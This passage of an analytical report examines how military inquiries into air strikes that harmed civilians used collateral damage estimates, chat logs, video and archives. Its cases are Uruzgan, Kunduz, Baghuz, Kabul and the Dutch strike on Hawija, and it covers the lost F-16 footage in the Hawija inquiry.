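An estimate can also go out of date quickly. Under the 2015 edition, analysts who cannot use an image less than 90 days old must tell the commander about the additional risk. In the warehouse example, the image of 3 March was 93 days old when the analysts finished on 4 June. If they relied on it, an investigator should look for that warning to the commander. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the American research organisation CNA, proposes software that would alert operators when people enter the target area or conditions no longer match the estimate. If the software saved these alerts, an investigator could see when operators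 received them.

A collateral damage estimate cannot show that the target was lawful, because analysts assume that others have already validated the target. It also cannot show that the strike was proportionate, because the formula leaves out military advantage, which the proportionality rule weighs against expected civilian harm. The casualty cut-off only determines who may approve a strike, so an estimate below it does not show that the strike was legal.

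Defenders of the method point out that a wrong estimate does not prove a breach. According to Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, the actual result is only evidence of whether the attackers' analysis was reasonable.

### Forecast and actual harm

Comparing an estimate with a death toll can mislead. Under the 2009 edition, the estimate includes civilians injured as well as killed, so a forecast of 20 casualties is not a forecast of 20 deaths. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also warn against presenting the figure as an expected "casualty count".

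McNeal's figures for Central Command, published in about 2011, are favourable to the method. Civilian casualties occurred in less than 1 per cent of the pre-planned operations that followed it. Of those cases, 70 per cent resulted from a failure to identify the target correctly, 22 per cent from a weapon malfunction, and only 8 per cent from a conscious decision that the military advantage outweighed the expected harm. At these rates, 10,000 operations would lead to fewer than 100 incidents, and commanders would have knowingly accepted civilian casualties in fewer than eight of them.

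McNeal concludes that the method is a powerful way to reduce civilian casualties. But a low estimate is weak evidence that a particular strike was safe, because 92 per cent of the incidents in the same figures had causes that the method does not cover. The figures also count only how often the military recorded any civilian casualties, so they cannot be used to check how close each forecast came to the number of people harmed.

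They also depend on the military noticing the casualties. CNA's *Lessons From Mosul and Raqqa* (2024) advises armed forces not to dismiss outside reports just because they can't confirm them with their own information. It treats low official casualty counts as a symptom of wider trouble anticipating civilian harm. If a force misses deaths after its strikes, it cannot learn that its forecasts were too low. Larry Lewis and Ryan Goodman describe this as a vicious cycle in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* (2018).

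A 2010 study that Lewis co-wrote for the Joint Staff called for checking the method against real-world data. The 2018 article said that nobody had done this, and that a proper comparison might also reveal cases where analysts overestimate the harm. In early 2021 Lewis told Defense Daily that strikes on buildings were still causing civilian casualties that planners had not anticipated.

The Pentagon responds that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, according to Defense Daily. Both sides may be partly right. The weapon radii come from tests, computer models and combat observations, and the military rounds them up to be cautious. But the number of people in a building often comes from a table of social habits, and if that number is wrong, a well-tested radius does not correct it.

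Research on the 2017 battle for Raqqa, Syria, points to the same weakness. The Rand Corporation found that US forces had followed their policies and considered the risk to civilians but had not done enough to prevent avoidable harm, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). Rand named poor intelligence as one of the main causes and did not accuse the coalition of violating the law of war.

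A strike in Mosul, Iraq, on 17 March 2017 shows how much an outcome can differ from what planners expected. A US aircraft dropped a 558-pound bomb with a delayed fuze on a building to kill two snipers. According to the military's investigation, the bomb set off explosives the Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Planners did not make even an informal estimate just before the strike, because the snipers were within 65 metres of Iraqi troops and earlier analysis had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside.

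The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that the commander who approved the strike did not know about the civilians and would have refused if he had. John Emery, a scholar who has written about the method, told Defense Daily that the military had been negligent and had assumed away a risk its own earlier assessment had identified. Before the strike, Central Command received conflicting information about whether the risk to civilians was high. Without an estimate from the final minutes, no worksheet shows how the planners dealt with that conflict.

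## How have military inquiries used chat logs, video and approval records?

The investigators in Mosul had to use messages, video and interviews to work out what the planners had known. Many inquiries into fast-moving strikes depend on the same material. Four cases show what it can prove: a convoy in Uruzgan in 2010, a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, a crowd in Baghuz in 2019 and a car in Kabul in 2021. Each time, American forces settled on the target during the operation, so chat logs, recordings and video mattered more than any target folder.

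### A convoy in Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The commander of a nearby Special Forces unit believed the vehicles carried insurgents trying to outflank the unit. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured, while the Los Angeles Times (2011) later reported at least 15 dead.

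Several teams had watched the convoy for more than four hours. A Predator drone crew in Nevada controlled the camera. Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat channel. An air controller with the ground unit or at a nearby command post linked the drone crew to the ground commander, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The newspaper later obtained the official transcript of the radio traffic and cockpit talk through a US Freedom of Information Act request and published it as *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011).

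In the chat, the screeners reported seeing children. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a Geographical Imaginations essay with page references to the investigation file, says the drone's pilot relayed this to the ground unit as "possible" children. In the cockpit transcript, the pilot complains that the screeners are quick to report children but not a rifle. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, could therefore see that the warning weakened when the pilot relayed it. The ground commander's testimony alone would have shown only an honest belief that the vehicles were hostile. McHale also questioned the pilot and could check the answers against what was recorded on the day.

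McHale concluded that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*, in The Spokesman-Review, quotes his report as calling the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". McHale also found that command posts in Afghanistan had failed to analyse the situation properly or give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. The cockpit transcript covers only part of the failure because it can't include warnings that headquarters never sent. Someone who read only the transcript would probably put too much of the blame on the crew.

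McHale also learned from the interviews that one of the people overseeing the screeners was a civilian contractor, which a chat log might not have shown. The Army captain who ordered the strike had relied partly on the contractor's analysis.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the force, reprimanded four officers, including senior battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior officers. These measures were administrative, not criminal. He also asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew separately. The changes to training included standard terms for use under stress, which might have helped when "children" became "possible children" between two channels. The public could check much of this reasoning because the Pentagon released the file, in 28 parts according to the ACLU's *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011).

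### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The attack killed 42 people, including 14 MSF staff, according to MSF (2016). Major General William Hickman investigated it under the Army's rules for command investigations, with two other generals from outside Afghanistan and more than a dozen specialists. The team interviewed over 65 witnesses, and the military later released its report as U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016).

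The no-strike list was the most important record. The hospital was on it, so the force as a whole knew the building was protected. The gunship's crew did not have the list, because they took off 69 minutes early to answer an urgent request and nobody had loaded the data into the aircraft. On the way, one of the gunship's main communications systems failed, so it could not receive updates from several headquarters, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016). The crew thought they were firing at a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. The investigators found nobody had been shooting from the hospital.

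The gunship sent its target coordinates to the headquarters at Bagram air base about a minute before it opened fire. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, said that the headquarters had the hospital's coordinates and access to the no-strike list but did not notice the match, according to The Washington Times (2015). A minute may be too short for a manual check, but the gunship fired for about half an hour, and an officer who compared the two sets of coordinates during that time could have called for it to stop.

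Phone records from that half-hour provide an independent check on the military's account. American officials told reporters that the attack began at about 02:08 and that MSF staff started calling at about 02:19. The calls were relayed through several levels of command before the Special Forces commander on the ground realised what the gunship was hitting and stopped it at about 02:38. KPBS (2016) reports that MSF maintains the attack lasted more than an hour. Campbell said in November 2015 that the headquarters took 17 minutes to understand the calls, by which time the gunship had stopped firing. It is unclear from these accounts how much of the delay occurred at each level, but the investigators judged that several people responded inadequately to the calls.

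The military disciplined the sixteen service members, none of whom faced criminal charges, and began to require crews to load no-strike data before take-off, as the Press Herald reported. MSF called the attack a war crime and demanded an independent investigation. The records help explain its objection. They support the finding that the crew didn't know they were attacking a hospital, but they also show that the force had the information to prevent the attack and failed to get it to the crew.

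### A crowd in Baghuz, 2019

People inside the military disagreed about what the records of the Baghuz strike showed. On 18 March 2019, during the last battle against the Islamic State in Syria, an American jet dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd near the town of Baghuz. A jet then dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on survivors. The military first counted about 70 dead, most of them women and children, and later assessments raised the number to 80, according to Ramming Chappell (2024).

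The *New York Times* revealed the strike in November 2021. It reported that analysts had watched the strike live from an operations centre in Qatar, and that one of them typed in the chat that the force had just bombed 50 women and children. An Air Force lawyer told the units involved to preserve the video and other evidence, and reported the strike as a possible war crime. US Central Command first acknowledged the strike publicly after the newspaper sent it these findings, according to Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike*.

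The chat message is strong evidence that someone in the force could recognise women and children on a screen. But the analyst sent it after the first bomb fell, so it cannot prove that the officer who approved the strike had been warned. That officer may have been looking at another source. According to Task & Purpose, an earlier military inquiry had recommended that units coordinate with any coalition surveillance aircraft in the area, which suggests that the strike team had not made full use of the available video.

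The defense secretary then asked General Michael Garrett to review the strike and the earlier inquiries. Garrett's team of 20 examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. U.S. Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022), the public version of the review, reports that the ground commander authorised strikes to defend Syrian allies against a counterattack and "repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the strike areas". Garrett accepted that civilians were within range of the blast and that the commander had relied on data that was "not fully accurate". He found no violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement, because the commander had acted reasonably on that data.

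This applies the reasonable commander test to one officer. It leaves open whether the force could feasibly have obtained the clearer picture before the bombs fell, which is a separate question under the duty to take precautions. It is also hard to tell from the summary who gave the confirmations, what those people had looked at, or why the confirmations were wrong.

Garrett was more critical of how officers handled the paperwork. They submitted both the credibility review and the command investigation late. They also never completed the administrative steps to close the case, so it did not appear in the military's reports to Congress and was still open in May 2022. Garrett attributed this to failures to follow policy and found no evidence of concealment. A person quoted by Common Dreams (2022) disputed that the reporting was merely late: "We believe there was no reporting." Garrett does not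 mention the lawyer's request to preserve video in the public summary, so outsiders can't tell whether the 29 hours included all the footage the lawyer wanted saved.

Nobody faced discipline after the Pentagon's review of the Baghuz strike. Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* says the review also found that most of the dead were probably Islamic State fighters, and objects that the Pentagon did not explain how it had decided who was a civilian. For judging who was a civilian, the raw video and the definition of a fighter would be more useful to an outside reader than the review's conclusion.

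### A car in Kabul, 2021

The team behind the Kabul strike had extensive video but misread it. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. US officials first said the strike had destroyed a vehicle full of explosives, but the Pentagon later called it a "tragic mistake".

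Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike team's communications and the data and intelligence it had used, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). His team also interviewed 29 people. Said found no violation of law and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to read ambiguous evidence as supporting it.

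The surveillance had lasted eight hours. Analysts expecting an attack treated ordinary acts, such as picking up a laptop bag, as suspicious, according to The Intercept (2021). Toyota Corollas are common in Kabul, so the type of car was also weak evidence. Each observation seemed to confirm the last, but none distinguished a bomber from an aid worker. Said also told reporters that the footage showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, but that the child was easy to miss in real time.

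Said proposed placing someone in the strike team to question its conclusions and point out when the behaviour on screen could just as easily be innocent, according to Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*.

Confirmation bias explains how a team could be honestly wrong for eight hours, but it does not show that the mistake was reasonable. Human Rights Watch (2021) argued that the reported facts were compelling evidence that the team had failed to take all feasible steps to minimise civilian harm. Said called the errors "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved", and recommended no punishment. Such a description may be accurate, but it makes individual responsibility harder to establish.

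The Pentagon classified Said's full report and published a fact sheet. In 2023 a lawsuit by the *New York Times* led to the release of 66 redacted pages from a separate Central Command investigation, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone strike* (2023). Sworn statements in those pages show that several military officials learned within 20 minutes that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties on the video. The statements are important evidence about the official account after the strike, but much less useful for deciding what the team believed when it fired.

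### Routine cases

Most reports of civilian harm never receive this much attention. Two large studies of military files show what usually happens.

*In Search of Answers*, a 2020 report by the Columbia Law School Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group, draws on 228 investigations from Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria and on interviews with current and former officers, officials and civil society representatives. Most of the files were full administrative investigations under the Army's rules, and they covered shootings by ground troops as well as air strikes.

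Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, analysed 1,311 civilian casualty assessments that the *New York Times* had obtained through information requests and lawsuits. Reporters then visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military had accepted as credible and about three dozen that it had dismissed or not yet assessed. In 35 of the 60 accepted cases, they could find both the exact point of impact and survivors or witnesses.

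| | Columbia and CIVIC | Khan |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 228 investigations | 1,311 assessments, out of at least 2,866 |
| Period | 2002–2015 | September 2014 to January 2018 |
| Type of inquiry | Mostly full administrative investigations | Mostly short credibility assessments |
| Investigators visited the site | 16 per cent | 1 case |
| Investigators interviewed civilian witnesses | 21.5 per cent | 2 cases |

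The two columns are not directly comparable. In Afghanistan, American troops were often close to the scene, whereas much of the later war in Iraq and Syria took place from the air over territory the Islamic State held. In 2014 the military also introduced a short assessment between the first report and a full investigation, as Mahanty (2020), a co-author of the Columbia and CIVIC study, explains. The change let the military look at many more allegations but reduced contact with survivors and made it harder to learn lessons.

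Mahanty gives an example of what investigators could find using the longer procedure. In 2008 American soldiers in eastern Afghanistan shot Naiz Mohamed, whom they believed to be planting a bomb. The military investigated without any outside request, taking 40 days and producing a report of more than 92 pages. The investigating officer interviewed Mohamed's family and neighbours and established that he had been repairing an irrigation ditch. A senior commander reviewing the findings wrote that the company commander had failed to identify an enemy threat and had caused an unnecessary death.

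Site visits can change an investigation's findings. An unpublished Defense Department study found that in 90 per cent of the Afghan cases it analysed, the first aerial damage assessment had missed civilian casualties that ground troops later found, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020). Yet Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* reports that investigators who skipped steps such as site visits rarely explained why, and that their superiors still accepted their conclusions.

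Although the military relied on video, Khan found that most of the later assessments ended before anyone watched footage. Assessors first compared each allegation with the strike logs. More than half of the rejected allegations failed because assessors found no matching strike, or too many possible matches. About a quarter failed because they lacked details such as a specific location. One officer closed a case about a strike on a funeral after searching the logs for strikes near a cemetery. The mourners had been at the dead man's house, and Khan found that 11 people had died there.

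The military accepted 216 of the 1,311 allegations, or about one in six. None of the records included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. One mentioned a "possible violation" of the rules of engagement in the procedure for identifying a target. Assessors recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 per cent of the credible cases. Mahanty does not report how often the earlier investigators found fault, but writes that they sometimes had reason to suspect that soldiers had falsified a first report to hide civilian harm.

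When assessors did compare video with chat logs, they sometimes found serious errors. In February 2017 an air strike in West Mosul hit a car that a strike team had identified as a car bomb. The footage showed people gathered on the pavement beside it, but nobody had mentioned them in the chat before the strike. Reviewers also found no evidence that the car was a bomb. A review of imagery from another case, near Raqqa in November 2016, found that a supposed explosives factory was probably a cotton gin. The "secondary explosions" that had helped justify further strikes were reflections from a nearby building.

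The same records were much weaker as evidence that nobody had died. After a strike in the Zerai district of Mosul in January 2017, assessors watched 82 seconds of footage, saw no civilian casualties and dismissed the allegation. The newspaper's reporters established that the strike had killed 16 civilians, and the Pentagon acknowledged the casualties in September 2020 after years of inquiries from the newspaper. Rescuers often wait before approaching a bombed house because they fear a second strike, so a short clip may end before anyone carries out a body.

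A declassified U.S. military file (2022) shows how an assessment of a strike on a sedan relied on such evidence. The officer who approved the attack had decided that it would be proportionate even if there was a child in the car. Afterwards someone posted an "unofficial" damage report that no adult males had left the vehicle. Reviewers saw no civilians passing before the strike, and nobody treating casualties or removing bodies after it. They concluded that the strike had killed enemies and that the allegation was not credible. The approval entry is good evidence that the officer considered the possibility of a child, but the video reveals little about whether one was in the car.

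Khan's ground reporting suggests that these weaknesses distorted the overall picture. In military records, misidentification played a part in 4 per cent of the credible cases, but it was a major factor in 17 per cent of the incidents at the sites Khan visited. The records listed dead or injured children in 27 per cent of cases, while the reporters found them in 62 per cent. These gaps probably do not measure military error exactly, because reporters could check only places they could reach and where they could trace survivors, and the newspaper had received fewer than half of the known assessments.

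The two studies also differ on who first reported the harm. Mahanty attributes 88 per cent of the credible incidents from 2015 to 2017 to internal military reports. Khan traces about 37 per cent of the credible allegations to earlier investigations by journalists or non-governmental organisations. The two figures can't both describe the same cases. Differences in the files or in how the researchers classified a first report may explain the gap.

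### Changes since the studies

Several of these criticisms later affected policy. In 2022 the Pentagon issued an action plan on civilian harm after years of pressure from Congress, campaigners and the press, according to *Department of Defense Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*. The Pentagon worded the plan to avoid creating new customary law.

The Pentagon's 2023 instruction on civilian harm made the process more uniform. Regional commands must have an assessment cell and a coordinator. If an allegation lacks a date or location, the cell should try to get it from the source where practicable and search for matching strikes across a suitable area and period. These rules address the main reasons assessors had rejected earlier allegations. The instruction also requires commands to archive assessments and, as far as practicable, accurate data on operations. A unit that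 finds no matching operation can still recommend ending the assessment, so the result still depends on the quality of the logs.

It is less clear how much practice has changed. The Department of War confirmed that three strikes in Yemen in 2025, including the one near Saada, harmed civilians, killing a total of 153 people and injuring 243. The units involved did not visit any of the sites or interview witnesses. The department did use interviews and site visits in a newly completed assessment of a 2018 air-supported ground operation at Al Baghdadi in Iraq, which found that eight civilians had died. Fifteen more reports about Yemen were still being assessed in February 2026. Pete Hegseth's staff cuts have since made it harder to judge whether the newer procedures would work with enough people.

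### Should militaries investigate themselves?

Critics object that an armed force has an interest in clearing itself, and that it chooses which records to consult and which to publish. In many of Khan's cases, the command that approved a strike also assessed it. One special operations unit took a single paragraph to reject a report of up to nine deaths, stating that it had reviewed its strikes and found no evidence of civilian casualties. After the Baghuz review, CIVIC complained that the military was again asking the public to trust "its own investigation of its own conduct". Garrett was only partly an outsider, because he had led the Army's headquarters for the Middle East until ten days before the strike, according to Army Times' *Four-star to review 2019 Syria strike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021).

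If a strike team mistakes a civilian for a fighter, its records will describe the dead person as a fighter, and even a conscientious, impartial investigator who relies on them may repeat the mistake. Larry Lewis and a colleague made this point in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Pentagon study. With few troops on the ground, they wrote, it was reasonable to expect military reports to undercount misidentifications. Khan's figures of 4 and 17 per cent are consistent with that prediction.

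Garrett's summary explicitly rejects the claim that the system contains an inherent conflict of interest. The military's strongest argument is the Department of War's point that it can use operational plans and intelligence that outside organisations do not have, and that their information can be incomplete or wrong. This is a serious advantage, since an outsider in Uruzgan could have counted the dead but would not have known that a screener had reported children. Internal reporting also reveals cases that nobody else has noticed, such as the death of Naiz Mohamed. In 78 per cent of the Afghan investigations in the Columbia and CIVIC study, officers confirmed harm without a site visit or an interview with a civilian.

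Self-reporting depends on people being willing to report, but in a 2013 survey that Mahanty cites, only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing a civilian. The officers Mahanty's team interviewed thought investigations were valuable for discipline, tactics and public trust, but said the word "investigation" could make people less open because they associated it with punishment. An outside prosecutor might make people even less open, though a commander who never punishes anyone creates a different problem.

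Commanders can also act on findings without waiting for a trial or a public inquiry. The rule on loading no-strike data into gunships was a direct response to the failure in Kunduz. Evidence of learning is much weaker in routine cases. Only a quarter of the credible assessments in Khan's study included further review, recommendations or lessons, and the forms had no boxes for the specific factors behind a fatal error, which made patterns hard to find. The drone crew in Uruzgan discounted signs that a convoy was civilian, and a strike team in Kabul made a similar mistake eleven years later.

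The command that holds the secret files does not have to control the conclusion. An investigator from outside the command can have security clearance, and a military can let outsiders test its findings by publishing its reasons and as much of the evidence as secrecy allows. The inquiries into Uruzgan and Kunduz were also internal, but the release of redacted files let others compare the findings with the messages, times and witness accounts behind them. The public has a two-page summary of the Baghuz inquiry. MSF, whose phone calls were part of the Kunduz evidence, received a two-hour oral briefing and first saw the report on the day the military published it, nearly seven months after the attack.

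## Why do strike records go missing, and must they be kept?

The inquiries into Uruzgan, Kunduz, Baghuz and Kabul all had messages or video to examine. A Dutch inquiry into an air strike on Hawija, Iraq, asked for a video of the damage for more than a year, until the defence ministry replied that the video no longer existed. Two months after the inquiry published its report, the ministry found the video in its archives. Investigators have since traced how the file moved between servers over ten years, so the case shows in unusual detail how an armed force can lose track of a record.

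### The strike on Hawija

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in an industrial part of Hawija, setting off a much larger explosion. *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), the summary of an American command investigation, lists 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged. The investigating officer found that civilian casualties were probable but that the attack was lawful. The Dutch government now accepts that at least 70 civilians died. In a later debate in the Dutch lower house, one member put the number at 85.

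The collateral damage estimate largely failed to predict this outcome because the American method leaves out secondary explosions. According to The Intercept (2022), an official in charge of targeteers at US Central Command later defended the estimate as "perfectly accurate", citing that exclusion. He also wrote that his staff had spent hours reworking the target to make the estimate "executable". That work could do little about the main danger, the explosives in the target itself.

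*Defence ministry was aware Hawija bombing was risky* (DutchNews.nl, 2020) reported that, according to ministry documents released that year, military chiefs went ahead with the bombing despite a separate warning that the impact could exceed the official estimate. They judged the expected knock-on effect "not excessive given the expected military advantage". Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm, learned that at least one other coalition member had refused the strike because of the available intelligence. An investigator with only the estimate would have concluded that the military chiefs foresaw less harm than they did.

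The Dutch parliament called for an independent inquiry in May 2020, and the government appointed a commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, which published its report in January 2025. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) summarises the main criticisms. The Dutch force had no intelligence of its own on the target and could not verify what the Americans supplied. The Dutch officer with the power to refuse a strike had no military lawyer on hand. The United States and its closest intelligence partners developed the targets and passed them to other allies, who did not get full access to the intelligence before or after an attack.

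The commission also criticised the after-action report. The commander of the Dutch detachment in Jordan had telephoned The Hague within hours of the strike to say that civilians might have died, but he ticked "no" for suspected civilian casualties on the after-action form because he had not seen "hard evidence". Dutch prosecutors received the form at the end of June 2015 and saw no reason to investigate. They began a fact-finding inquiry only after the ministry sent them two American investigations in February 2016, and closed it in November 2017 without opening a criminal case.

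### Four minutes of video

About nine hours after the strike, two other Dutch F-16s passed Hawija on their way back from a different mission, and the detachment had asked their pilots to look at the damage. They had to keep their distance because an American drone was already over the site, but one filmed the area in daylight. Commissie Brouwer's *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)* (2026), the report of a second inquiry under Harm Brouwer, a former head of the Dutch prosecution service, reconstructs what happened to the recording.

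An F-16 records its cockpit displays on a removable disk, and the next flight records over it. Under the detachment's rules, pilots were to save clips only from missions in which they had used weapons. The crews passing Hawija that morning had not used any, so their footage would normally have disappeared within a day or so. But someone copied 4 minutes and 25 seconds of it to a server within an hour of landing. That person reasonably filed it with the videos of the attack, but the attack's folder was dated 2 June, so anyone searching the mission archive for footage from 3 June found nothing.

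Sorgdrager's commission first asked for the footage in August 2021. In October a ministry official returned the commission's list of requests with the footage marked as present and classified. The entry was correct, though Brouwer could not establish how it got there. The commission still did not receive the video, and it asked again in February 2022 but gave the wrong date. In November 2022 the officer who managed the Hawija file told a colleague that the footage had not been worth keeping and that new data had overwritten it the following day. The ministry passed this to the commission as fact, and the commission stopped asking for the footage.

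The officer, an experienced F-16 pilot, was reasoning from how the recorders worked and had not checked any log showing that the video was gone. That summer he had also asked Leeuwarden air base for everything it held on the strike, including the second flight, because victims were suing the Dutch state. He already had video of the attack, so he excluded "weapon system video" from the request. Staff at the base most probably took this to mean the whole video folder and left it out. When the footage did not arrive, he concluded that it no longer existed.

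Other people came across some or all of the video without realising its significance. In June 2021 Sorgdrager's commission visited Volkel air base, where the complete folder was available in the briefing room. The commission left with a compilation of 2 minutes and 17 seconds. The last 26 seconds came from the footage it would soon request, but nobody noticed. The letters "TV" on the screen distinguished the daylight shots from the night attack, which had been filmed in infrared. The ministry used the same compilation to brief four defence ministers and gave a copy to prosecutors. In early 2023 a staff member preparing a public list of Dutch air strikes opened the original video, but did not know that anyone was looking for it.

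A journalist at *de Volkskrant* doubted the ministry's explanation because officials had never given it in reply to his earlier questions. The newspaper published an article about the missing footage on 24 March 2025. The ministry found the footage two days later and told parliament the next day that it had been on a system at Leeuwarden (Ministerie van Defensie, 2025).

### What the footage changed

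Sorgdrager's commission watched the video on 31 March 2025. Two days later, it wrote to the minister that the attack had wiped out the whole industrial zone, not only the target complex, and had destroyed part of the nearest residential area (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025). The commission kept its main conclusion, that the Dutch had lacked intelligence and knowingly taken risks, but it now held that the visible damage alone should have led the detachment commander to report suspected civilian casualties. It argued that if he had, prosecutors would have started an investigation at once.

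Three outside investigators later examined the commander's conduct and cleared him. Ministerie van Defensie's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a letter from the minister to parliament, gives their reasons. The investigators reviewed all of the more than 500 after-action forms from the first Dutch deployment and found a suspicion of civilian casualties on only one. Commanders had consistently reported only what they or a coalition partner could establish as fact. The investigators thought that the video showed extensive damage but nothing that pointed to civilian casualties, and that normal life had resumed.

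The two findings on the commander's honesty conflict less than they appear to. He reported his suspicion by telephone and, following his colleagues' practice, left the entry on the form blank. But prosecutors relied on the form, and a blank entry could mean either that no one suspected any deaths or that no one had seen a body. They would have had the same problem with hundreds of other forms. Sorgdrager's reading of the video is the stronger one. People are usually at home at midnight, so a destroyed residential street is a reason to suspect deaths even if the camera shows no bodies nine hours later.

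Sorgdrager reopened her inquiry and published an addendum in January 2026, which concluded that the ministry had obstructed parliament's oversight in an unacceptable way. At a briefing on 9 June 2015, officials had shown the compilation to the defence minister. The addendum argued that those present must have understood that it was extremely unlikely that no civilians had died. Brouwer was more cautious about the briefing. He could not establish that anyone there had mentioned the second flight, or that the clip had run to the end, where the daylight footage was.

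The inquiries also disagreed about who had seen the full video in The Hague. Several soldiers told Sorgdrager's commission that they had watched it there soon after the strike. Brouwer's investigators searched the ministry's systems and concluded that the full version did not reach The Hague until February 2024. In the first days, people most probably saw a 31-second compilation with seven seconds of the daylight footage. Server logs are better evidence of a file's location than ten-year-old memories, although the logs from 2015 were incomplete.

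### Was the video withheld?

In April 2025 Sorgdrager's commission complained that the ministry had withheld crucial footage, but said it could not yet tell whether anyone had done so knowingly. The footage had been in the archives at Leeuwarden and Volkel throughout the commission's original inquiry. Commissie Brouwer found no sign of intent. It blamed misunderstandings, job changes, confusing terms and poor organisation, and called the result a regrettable coincidence.

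This account has some gaps. Somebody at Volkel opened the folder with the video on 9 March 2023, and Brouwer could not find out who or why. The ministry's staff gave two different accounts of how they found the file in 2025. Brouwer's team spoke to about 30 people but kept no minutes of most conversations, and an army or air force colonel ran its secretariat. Sorgdrager's commission had recommended that the investigators be able to question soldiers under oath.

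Even so, the evidence suggests a mistake more than deliberate concealment. Someone hiding the footage is unlikely to have left copies at two air bases, marked it as present on a list for the inquiry, or handed over a compilation that contained part of it. That does not excuse the ministry, which gave an official inquiry a definite answer without requesting the file for that inquiry from either base that held the mission archive.

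Brouwer also criticised the ministry's policy of giving investigators only what they asked for. The ministry had adopted it so that nobody could accuse it of steering the inquiry. But outsiders who do not know how a force files its records will often ask for the wrong thing, and in this case a slightly wrong date or term was enough for a request to miss relevant records. The ministry has since agreed to discuss with each new commission what it can offer without a request.

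### How records disappear

Overwriting is the quickest way to lose a record and a real risk for most cockpit video, although it was the wrong explanation for the daylight footage at Hawija. The detachment saved clips of the attack, about three and a half minutes from each display, and crews normally reused the disks. The complete recordings still existed on 4 June 2015, when the detachment used them to brief a military police officer who reported to prosecutors. An order that day to set the disks aside would have preserved all the footage from before and after the clips.

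Staff rotation removes the people who know what a file is and why it matters. Eleven Dutch detachments served in Jordan during the campaign. The officer who carried out the ministry's internal inquiry in 2016 had to finish several cases quickly before moving abroad. His memo reads as though he had used the daylight video. He later agreed that it reads that way, but he could not remember watching the video. He discussed the inquiry with the new officer who took over the Hawija file in April 2023, but the two now disagree about whether they discussed the missing footage. The new officer gained remote access to the video in February 2024 and did not realise for another year that anyone had wanted it.

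An archive can also hold a record that nobody can find. The squadron at Leeuwarden that received the mission files had no organised way of managing them until 2021. The central military archive received two copies of the folder in late 2024, before Sorgdrager published her report, but by then her commission had given up the search. The search was harder because the commission asked for the "second BDA" (battle damage assessment), a term the ministry had used in letters to parliament. Many officers used that term only for the American assessment and called Dutch footage something else. When the commission approached the central archive directly in 2022, staff directed it to a six-second clip.

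Secrecy also delayed the discovery of F-16 video of the strike. In 2020 the ministry refused requests from the public and parliament to release the video, applying a general policy based on a 2018 court ruling without opening the mission folder. If an official had looked at the footage before deciding, the ministry would have known five years earlier that it existed.

In a coalition, much of the evidence belongs to another country. Dutch aircraft bombed Hawija, but the Americans made the official damage assessment and investigated the civilian deaths. The American command completed the main investigation in September 2015. The Dutch defence ministry tried several times to get it and received a classified copy in January 2016, without the 24 annexes of supporting documents. It obtained a declassified copy with the annexes more than four years later, in April 2020, after journalists had used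 the US Freedom of Information Act.

Records can be deleted routinely or deliberately. On 4 June 2015 the ministry's operations staff confirmed that they had received a film file from Jordan, probably the first video of the strike to reach The Hague, but Brouwer could not find it. Some systems automatically closed a user's account 20 days after the person left, and some officers regularly emptied their mailboxes. Nothing suggests that anyone wanted to destroy this file, but an investigator can no longer prove what it contained.

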